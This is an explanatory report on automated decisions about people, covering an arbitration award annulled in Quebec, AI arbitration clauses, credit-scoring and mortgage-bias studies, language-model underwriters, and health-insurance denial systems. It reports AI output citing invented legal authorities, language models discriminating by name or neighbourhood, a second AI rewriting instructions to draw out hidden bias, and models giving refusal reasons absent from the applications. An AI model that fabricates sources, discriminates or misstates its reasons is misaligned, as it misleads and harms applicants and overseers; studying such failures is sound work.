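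Arbitration law made this a hard case. A Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, since the parties agreed to accept the arbitrator's reading of it. Sheehan rejected the argument that the 90-day deadline violated public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. Jeanniot's result may well have been right, and the next arbitrator could reach it again.

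Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had to choose an arbitrator jointly from a list of ten, and were entitled to expect that the person they chose would decide the case and give his own reasons. The breach was serious enough to justify annulment because the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

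The judgment doesn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. Sheehan left open what should happen if an arbitrator relied on AI only slightly or for a less important issue, or if an award contained some wrong references. He also left open whether a decision might survive an ordinary appeal, where a court can review whether the result was correct. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the case, suggests that this was the first time a state court had set aside an award drafted by AI, and that the reasoning is likely to interest courts elsewhere because Quebec's rule closely resembles the international ones.

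The case supports the consent principle, since the judge protected the parties' choice of decision-maker without asking whether the decision was right. By the same logic, an AI draft should be acceptable if the parties agreed to one, as they do under the American Arbitration Association's rules. But under those rules they also agree that a human will review the draft. If the human signs without reading it, the parties haven't received the procedure they chose, and a court might annul that award too.

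But they would have trouble proving it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented case. Better models and automatic citation checks would remove the clue that exposed Jeanniot. The American association's parties never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the human changed any of it. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses in any later lawsuit. Giving both sides the draft along with the signed award would make the promise of human review much easier to check.

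### Standard terms

Two construction firms with lawyers can protect their own interests, but tenants, borrowers and employees mostly sign whatever the other side has written, and a clause about AI could be one of fifty paragraphs. Arbitration clauses are already common in such contracts. According to the consumer-law organisation NCLC, the American Arbitration Association's old consumer rules listed residential rentals, consumer credit and insurance among their examples of consumer agreements.

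If only one side chooses the arbitrator, it can pick one that leaves the other side worse off. In another invented example, a customer has a $40,000 claim against a company and a 70% chance of winning before a human arbitrator, so her claim is worth $28,000 on average before costs. An AI arbitrator would save each side $3,000 in costs. The company would gain from using the AI if her chance of winning before it were below 77.5%, and she would gain if it were above 62.5%. If the company alone chose, it could pick an AI that gave her a chance below 62.5%, and she would lose by the switch.

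| Her chance of winning before the AI | Customer's average gain or loss | Company's average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +$7,000 | −$1,000 |
| 70% | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| 60% | −$1,000 | +$7,000 |
| 40% | −$9,000 | +$15,000 |

If both sides know these chances and either can refuse, they will use the AI only when both expect to gain. Their agreement then protects them against a biased system without a regulator having to measure the bias. If the company alone decides and writes the AI into its standard terms, it gains most from the system that is worst for her, and her signature no longer shows that she expects to benefit.

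The two sides rarely know their chances equally well. The American Arbitration Association offers a separate tool, the Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's documents. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes it as an aid to planning and settlement. A company with hundreds of similar disputes could run them through the simulator and learn which types it tends to win, while a tenant with one dispute would learn much less. Publishing results by type of claim and party would reduce that advantage.

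The timing of consent also matters. Someone signing a lease hardly expects to sue over it, but once her landlord has kept her deposit, she knows what is at stake and can get advice. The association's procedure protects the responding party by allowing ten business days to accept or refuse after a claim arrives. But Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree in advance, and Law360 expects lawyers to experiment with contract clauses for AI arbitration, some of which would keep the right to opt in or out when a case begins. A clause without that right gives a tenant or employee much weaker protection.

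The right to refuse an AI arbitrator is only as valuable as the alternative. If the contract already requires arbitration, someone who refuses the AI gets a human arbitrator and perhaps never a court. Cost can also make the choice meaningless. A tenant trying to recover a $1,500 deposit has little reason to use a process with a $2,500 filing fee, even though the award may shift the fee to the landlord.

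Vos imagines litigants who prefer a ruling in minutes, at little or no cost, to waiting months or years for a judge. If the delay already existed, the AI gives them an extra option, and accepting it can be sensible. It would be different if a court or company let its human service get worse to push people towards the AI. A reasonable test is whether people who refuse the AI still get a human decision at least as quickly and cheaply as they did before the AI was available.

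Competition helps a tenant only if some landlords offer different terms. Her own AI agent could read forty leases overnight and reject every one with a clause she dislikes, which would make her consent far better informed than it is today. But if all forty leases contain the same clause, she must accept it or go without a flat. An existing employee has even less freedom when her employer asks her to sign a new clause, because refusing may put her job at risk.

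Consent protects people least when they are still applying for a job, loan or home. The employer, lender or landlord has no contract with them yet and can require them to accept AI screening as a condition of applying. Someone who needs a home will agree whatever she thinks of automated screening. Her consent would mean more if she could refuse and have a person assess her application, at no extra cost and before the flat goes to someone else.

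## Loans: whether automated lenders decide better, and for whom

People who need a loan can rarely insist that a human assess them, so it matters a lot how well the lender's software does it. Lending is the best field for testing automated decisions about people, because lenders automated early and eventually learn whether each borrower repays.

### From application to price

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes the usual steps for an American car loan. The dealer sends the customer's application to several lenders. Each lender buys a credit report, calculates its own score and puts the applicant in a risk tier, which helps set the interest rate. Software then approves the application, rejects it, or refers it to a human analyst if it is borderline or contains inconsistent data.

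The score comes from a model fitted to earlier loans. Logistic regression, the traditional kind, weights each item in the file, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Newer models combine many decision trees and can capture interactions, such as a debt that is risky only for someone with a low income. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark, though logistic models remain an important reference for regulators and lenders.

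The lender then turns the probability into a price. In a simple model from Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal?*, a lender breaks even when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *R*)*L* + *pS* = (1 + *ρ*)*L*

Here *L* is the loan, *R* the interest rate, *p* the probability of default, *S* what the lender recovers after a default, and *ρ* what its own money costs. For a one-year loan of $100 with *S* at $60 and *ρ* at 4%, the break-even rates are:

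| Probability of default | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 33.3% |

Higher rates also make default more likely, because the payments are larger. Above some level of risk, no rate breaks even and the lender refuses the loan. Below that level, a lender that can vary its rates charges riskier applicants more, so a bad prediction can hurt even someone who gets the loan. If the model puts a borrower's risk of default at 20% when it is really 10%, she pays about $1,200 a year too much on a $20,000 loan. The model therefore has to get the probabilities right as well as the ranking of borrowers, as *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) also points out.

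### Car loans in normal times and in a pandemic

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analyses a randomised experiment that provides the best comparison of human and automated underwriting. One of America's ten largest car lenders introduced an automated system in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to one or the other. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

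The automated loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. Their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, or 0.29 points after the researchers adjusted for differences in the borrowers, loans and cars. The lender clearly gained, but it is harder to say whether borrowers as a group were better off, because they defaulted less but paid higher rates. The experiment can't measure wrongful denials because of selective labels.

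Some of the human underwriters' mistakes came from their incentives. The lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and underwriters competed with other lenders for each deal. To win deals, they seem to have offered good terms to risky borrowers just below that limit. Automated loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years. The lender might also have reduced the problem by rewarding its staff differently.

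According to the published version of the study, humans and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did worse on risky and complex ones. This is some evidence against the common advice to automate the easy cases and give people the hard ones.

But the experiment covered a stable period. Khoei studied the arrival of Covid, using 179,968 loans from the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen. The chance that software made the decision jumped at certain credit scores, so borrowers just above and just below those scores were similar but had different chances of being assessed by a human. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions performed about equally well. After it began, automated loans became 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year, relative to human-approved ones, and 14.3 points more likely within three years.

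The second figure is hard to believe, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing one of the thresholds changed the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the method turns a difference in defaults of roughly one point into one of 14, and magnifies any error by the same factor. The direction of the effect is more credible, because lenders that automated everything also did worse than lenders that kept some analysts. Khoei found that human underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller and shorter loans. She suggests that they also gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated.

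The damage was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores, and lenders raised interest rates on automated loans for the same groups. Lenders that used both software and analysts moved only a little work to the analysts, because they had too few and couldn't quickly hire more. The two studies suggest that a lender should worry more about whether the economy still resembles the one in its data than about whether a case is complex. They also support having some human underwriters keep deciding loans so that they stay in practice, even if software does better in most years.

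### Who gets credit, and who pays more for it

Automation can also change who gets a loan. The clearest evidence comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided more than $800 billion in loans to American small businesses during the pandemic. The government fully guaranteed every loan and fixed the terms, so private lenders had no reason to care about default. But they received far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose whom to serve.

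Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that highly automated online lenders made 17.4% of the programme's loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. This could reflect who applied where, so they also looked at small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme. Compared with similar banks that didn't automate, the share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%. About 4.3 points of the increase remained after adjusting for loan size, location and other characteristics.

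Automated lenders could afford to process smaller loans, which Black-owned firms were more likely to need. Automation also seems to have reduced the influence of prejudice, since its effect was larger in places with more racial hostility. (One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which analyses documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.) But the software in this study checked payrolls and processed applications and didn't predict default, so the study is evidence for automating the paperwork rather than for credit scoring.

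Fuster and colleagues compared two credit-scoring models, logistic regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees), on 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They simulated the loans that competing lenders would offer using each model. Neither model used race.

| Group | Accepted: logistic | Accepted: forest | Rate: logistic | Rate: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
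| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The rates are in percentage points above or below the market average. The random forest predicted default better and accepted slightly more people from every group, but the difference between the average rates of Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers grew from 0.105 to 0.150 points. On a $200,000 mortgage, the difference grew from about $210 to $300 a year.

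This happens because a better model separates people whom a cruder one groups together. Suppose the old model gives ten borrowers a 5% risk, and the new one gives five of them a 2% risk and the other five 8%. The higher-risk five will now pay more, and the rest will pay less. If one racial group is overrepresented among the higher-risk five, its average rate goes up. The forest could also have been inferring race from the other data, but this seems to explain little of its advantage. Adding race to the logistic model produced less than 8% of the improvement in fit that came from switching to the forest.

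These are simulations, but more recent work on real lending decisions has similar results. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in who gets a mortgage and slightly larger gaps in what borrowers pay. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that race-blind software was still less likely to approve minority applicants, and that observable risk explained most of the gap in lenders' denials. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data accounted for at least some of it.

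So a more accurate model can increase lenders' profits, give more people loans and still raise borrowing costs for a group that already pays more. Whether that is better depends on whether loans should cost exactly what each borrower's risk implies.

### Language models as underwriters

Language models usually do worse than standard credit models at predicting default when the data are numbers in a table, according to earlier studies cited in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). Lenders have more reason to use them to read payslips and bank statements, but a biased reading can still distort the lending decision.

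In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were wider for people with weak credit. The researchers estimated that a Black borrower with a score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more interest over 30 years on an average loan. Other models from the period showed similar patterns, and racial cues such as names and cities also produced gaps.

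The researchers then told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared and the gap in rates fell to 0.14 points.

Some later models don't need the instruction, at least in tests that vary only names. Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England gave Google's Gemma 3 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. It approved both groups equally often. Inside the model, however, the difference between the two kinds of name grew from layer to layer. The researchers could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds by amplifying this difference and adding it back in the middle layers. The model had kept the racial information, even though it didn't affect approval rates in the original test. A second AI also disrupted the equal treatment by repeatedly rewriting the instructions, which brought out strong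 bias without anyone explicitly asking for it.

Tests that use applicants' names to detect bias may also be too easy to pass. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused. Each model saw every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own details were identical in both versions.

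Three of the four models refused the first version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white one. Tripathy and Buckmann had replicated their core results in the same model, so it seems that a model can pass a test based on names and fail one based on addresses. But the tests also differed in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues had no credit scores to give the models, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They also didn't test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to buy.

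Instructions against bias were unreliable here. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised the gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. A lender therefore has to test each instruction on each model it uses.

### What a refused applicant learns

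An American lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the main reasons and be specific, so it can't merely say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

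A lender using a simple scorecard can list the items that lowered the applicant's score the most. In a model made of decision trees, the effect of one item depends on the others, so a common way to measure it is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages an item's effect over every order of adding the items.

Suppose an average applicant has a 5% risk of default. Heavy debt alone would raise it to 9%, a short credit history alone to 7%, and both together to 17%. Debt adds 4 points if the lender counts it first and 10 if it counts it second, an average of 7. The short history adds 2 or 8, an average of 5, so the refusal notice would list debt first. But if the cut-off is 10%, an applicant with both problems could fix either one and be approved, which she can't tell from the list. The ranking can also change if the lender compares her with approved applicants instead of average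 ones, so two honest lenders could give different reasons for the same refusal.

Asking a language model for its reasons is riskier. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, some models cited applicants' credit history, which the applications didn't include. When told to be fair, Qwen 2.5 gave "Other" as a reason in 68.1% of refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, compared with 41.7% for the same applicants in white neighbourhoods. Applicants can't correct or dispute a reason that isn't specified. A lender could avoid much of this by using the language model only to extract figures from documents and a conventional model to decide.

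The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025 and adopted them in April 2026, and they took effect in July. The summary of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) doesn't list the notice among the changes. The biggest change concerns disparate impact, which means liability for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB now holds, for the first time in nearly 50 years, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the plan. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB.

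This makes the notice more important but also shows its limits. A woman in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood may read that her collateral was insufficient, but she can't know that the same application would have succeeded from a white neighbourhood. Only comparing many applications can reveal that, and the CFPB has dropped the kind of claim for which such comparisons matter most.

Lenders also look beyond credit reports to rent and employment records, which the Federal Reserve has warned can act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. She can complain to the CFPB, but it received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the year before, and is changing its complaint portal because of what it calls abuse by credit repair firms and influencers (Berry,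 *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, 2026).

### A card limit, a mortgage and a foreclosure

Setting low credit card limits is about as good a case for full automation as one could find. If a card issuer's software sets a customer's limit at $500 when $2,000 would have been safe, she loses little, and the issuer can raise the limit after a few months of on-time payments. Paying a human $100 to check the decision would probably cost more than the mistake. A low limit also lets the issuer see how people it might otherwise have refused repay, while risking little money.

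A mortgage refusal is more serious, because the seller may not wait for a later approval. The buyer can apply to other lenders, but this helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If each lender independently refused 10% of good applicants by mistake, three in a row would wrongly refuse only one in a thousand. If all three relied on the same system and data, they could still wrongly refuse one in ten.

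American mortgages are closer to the second case than car loans are. Khoei explains that many lenders run applications through the systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from them. A second lender may therefore put the same figures into the same software. An error in a credit report also follows the applicant from lender to lender until someone corrects it. The software either accepts an application or marks it for a human underwriter, so it doesn't issue final refusals. This safeguard protects applicants only if the lender is willing to do the extra work.

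An applicant refused by one lender may be unable to get a loan elsewhere, even when lenders use different systems. Howell and colleagues studied an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 applications for pandemic loans to traditional or automated lenders roughly at random. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a traditional lender were 5.8 percentage points more likely than other firms to end up with no loan from any lender in the programme. The first refusal came from a process with more human involvement than automated lending, so keeping a person in charge would not have made it easier to reverse.

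In a foreclosure, the lender takes and sells the home of a borrower who has fallen behind on her payments. If it later discovers that it recorded a payment wrongly, it can compensate her, but it usually can't return a house that another family has bought. Unlike underwriting, foreclosure requires someone to establish whether she missed the payments and judge whether a new payment plan would be reasonable. Once the house is sold, the lender never learns whether she would have caught up, so its records can't show which foreclosures were mistakes.

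Good results in approving loans are therefore little evidence that software should decide on foreclosures, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on foreclosures. Regulators are starting to look at the later stages of a loan. Colorado's new AI rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). AI can safely remind borrowers about payments and offer them more time, since a lender loses little if the AI is too generous for a month. But a human should examine the file before a foreclosure sale. If a wrongful foreclosure does $100,000 of harm, human checks at $100 each are worth their cost if they prevent one wrongful foreclosure per thousand files.

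## Insurance: whether a right of appeal makes a wrong denial reversible

Lenders rarely have to reconsider a loan they have refused, but an American patient whose health insurer won't cover a treatment has a right to appeal, first to the insurer and then, for some kinds of denial, to an independent reviewer. If software may make any decision that people can undo, a working appeal process would be a good reason to let it deny coverage. Many insurers have to report how many denials patients appeal and how many of those appeals succeed, which makes it easier to check whether the process works.

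### Price, payment and permission

Insurers make three main decisions about a customer, and the harm from a mistake differs a lot between them.

The first insurance decision is whether to insure someone and at what price. Automation is attractive here because human underwriters disagree widely about the same policy. A driver who gets an absurdly high quote can usually ask other insurers before her old policy runs out, but the harm is greater if they all use the same risk score.

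The second decision is whether to pay a claim after a loss. The fire or the operation has already happened, so the dispute is about money, and a late payment with interest makes up for much of the harm from a wrong denial. But a family that has lost its home may need the money immediately to pay for somewhere to sleep.

The third is prior authorisation, where the insurer decides before treatment and its answer may determine whether the patient gets it. Since January 2026, most public-sector health plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, according to the health magazine POZ. Even a week is a long wait for someone about to leave hospital.

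How much an appeal can repair also depends on the patient's savings. Suppose a nursing facility costs $400 a day and an appeal takes 20 days. A patient with $8,000 can stay, pay the bill and get the money back if she wins. A patient without it goes home, and even if she wins, she has gone 20 days without the rehabilitation she needed. In the earlier cost formula, the share of harm undone (*r*) is close to one for the first patient and could be close to zero for the second.

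### What happens to 100,000 denials

The best figures cover Medicare Advantage and Marketplace plans. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Marketplace plans are individual policies sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that these plans denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals.

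A third set of figures covers requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The health department's inspector general examined 19 Medicare Advantage companies for June 2024, and PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives the rates. Scaled to 100,000 denials each, the results are:

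| | Medicare Advantage, all requests | Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing | Marketplace claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 11,500 | 18,000 | about 310 |
| Overturned, at least in part | about 9,280 | 17,100 | about 105 |
| Never appealed | 88,500 | 82,000 | about 99,690 |

Across Medicare Advantage, about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged in 2024. Nobody publishes the number of patients affected, which is smaller because one patient can receive several denials.

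The marketplace column looks the worst but probably involves the least harm per denial, because these patients had already been treated. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% were that the treatment wasn't medically necessary. If a hospital files a new claim and gets paid, the old one still counts as denied. Even so, some patients end up with a bill they didn't owe, and in a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they could appeal to someone outside the insurer.

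### What a high overturn rate means

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. As with Eldridge's disability benefits, this figure isn't the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that some first requests may just have lacked a document. Still, some of the people who didn't appeal may have had good cases.

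The table below shows how much depends on the denials nobody appealed. In it, every overturned denial counts as a mistake and every upheld one as correct.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 100,000 | Share of wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,280 | 100% |
| 20% | 26,980 | 34% |
| 50% | 53,530 | 17% |
| 80.7% | 80,700 | 11.5% |

Appeals made wrong denials reversible only if few of the unappealed denials were wrong, and there are some signs that this isn't the case. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers still overturned more than eight in ten of the denials appealed. If only the people with the best cases had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the success rate. Differences between insurers also suggest that many unappealed denials were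 wrong. Patients at CVS Health appealed 19.9% of denials, the highest share, and California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High* reports that CVS reversed more than 90% of them. At Kaiser, patients appealed 1.6% of denials and won about half of those appeals.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because rules and patients changed between 2019 and 2024 and Kaiser is unusual in that it generally runs its own hospitals. But the inspector general drew a similar conclusion about skilled nursing, saying the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed", according to the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

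A low overturn rate wouldn't show that the first decisions were right either. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, only 28.7% of first appeals against prior authorisation denials succeeded in 2022. The first decisions may have been better, or the people hearing the appeals may have been stricter.

These figures mostly describe denials that insurers attribute to human clinicians, so they weaken the earlier argument that a human's mistakes do less harm because people challenge more of them. If patients rarely challenge denials whoever makes them, the first decision is usually final, and the error rate of first decisions matters most.

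### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lawsuit from a critic's point of view.

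The dispute is about nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it in place of doctors to cut off care. Potter adds that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

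The nH Predict complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News stories often report the 90% as the tool's error rate. But the patients who appealed were a small, self-selected group, so their success rate is very weak evidence about the other 99.8%.

In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company answers that it has never used nH Predict to deny care. It says the program helps staff plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home. Nurses and therapists called care coordinators can approve a stay but not deny one. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria and don't rely on the prediction.

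Both accounts could be partly true. The company accepts that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay. Even if a doctor judges each case honestly, a patient whom the program expects to leave on day 17 could be reviewed sooner and more often than one with a longer predicted stay. If each review carries a small risk of a wrongful denial, the schedule affects which patients lose care.

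*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the program nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

Federal Medicare law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's policy documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Quebec arbitration case, the court will ask whether people got the human decision they were promised, and it may never have to decide how accurate the software was. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works and whether it was designed to replace doctors'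 decisions, but not its source code or data.

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the denials. In May, Elkins told the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). That date may slip, because in September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved.

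### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna is fighting a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which checks whether a test or procedure matches the patient's diagnosis. According to the complaint, as Potter reports it, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second. Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it works on claims for treatment patients have already had, so nobody goes without care because of it.

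If the complaint is right about the speed, these were automated decisions with a doctor's name on them, since nobody can consider a medical claim in a second. Cigna's point about timing is fair, and it puts most of these denials in the low-stakes category. But speed also changes which claims are worth denying. Suppose a doctor costs $180 an hour. Spending five minutes on a $10 blood test costs $15, so the insurer would do better to pay the claim. A one-second review costs five cents, so denying the test saves nearly $10 unless the patient appeals. She probably won't appeal over $10, and a million such denials add up to $10 million.

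### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The pilot, called WISeR, runs in six states and covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private technology companies review the requests. A human clinician must review every denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, or skip the request and have Medicare examine the claim after treatment.

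Officials say the pilot will reduce fraud and contain costs, but some doctors and patients called it "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the way CMS has run the pilot, sued for the pilot's records and published about 1,000 pages. They show that one request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to respond within 72 hours. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*).

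A third company, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request until it was. This was probably the least harmful way to fail, because it made Medicare pay for some unnecessary procedures, whereas a backlog would have left patients in pain. The policy didn't last, and by March doctors in Ohio were complaining about long waits for Innovaccer's answers too.

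CMS pays the companies a share of the money their denials save. They lose the payment if the patient wins on appeal, and a poor score for accuracy and speed cuts their pay, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials and won 28.7% of those appeals, so appeals reversed about 1.8% of denials. If WISeR's rate is similar and a company earns $500 for a denial, appeals would cost it an average of about $9 per denial. Resubmission should be a better check, since CMS calculates the payment only after resubmission is finished, but it works only if doctors have time to try again.

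The first measured results appeared in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, in which use of steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% in the first six months relative to other states. Use of the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%, and use of untargeted treatments didn't change significantly. The data weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the drop among Medicare patients may be larger.

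The pilot clearly changed what doctors did. Some of the procedures it prevented must have been wasteful, since many of these treatments do little good for most patients. But the study only counted procedures, so it can't show how many of the prevented ones would have helped. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting approval. Patients whose doctors never request it don't appear in the denial figures and have nothing to appeal.

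The pilot is still running. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that a finding by Congress's audit office in May allowed Congress to vote on repealing it. The Senate rejected repeal along party lines on 16 July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### Instant payment and payment by measurement

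Disputes about denials can obscure how useful automation is when requests are approved. More than 90% of Medicare Advantage requests end in full approval, and those patients only need a quick answer. A CVS spokesman told The Epoch Times that the company approves over 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, many of them instantly. Outside health insurance, the American insurer Lemonade publicised a claim for a stolen coat that its software paid in three seconds, where a mistaken payment would have cost the insurer only the price of the coat.

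Insurers can also pay quickly by not assessing losses. Under an event-triggered (or parametric) policy, the insurer pays a fixed sum when an instrument records an agreed event, such as a flight landing three hours late or rainfall below 100 millimetres in a season. No adjuster visits and nobody judges whether the customer deserves the money, so little is left for a human or an AI to decide.

This weakness is called basis risk, the gap between the measurement and the loss. A farmer whose crop dies gets nothing if the nearest weather station records 104 millimetres. Jamaica had this problem with a $150 million catastrophe bond, a form of insurance that investors fund. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in July 2024, but the bond paid nothing because the air pressure didn't fall far enough. The bond paid in full after the much stronger Hurricane Melissa in October 2025.

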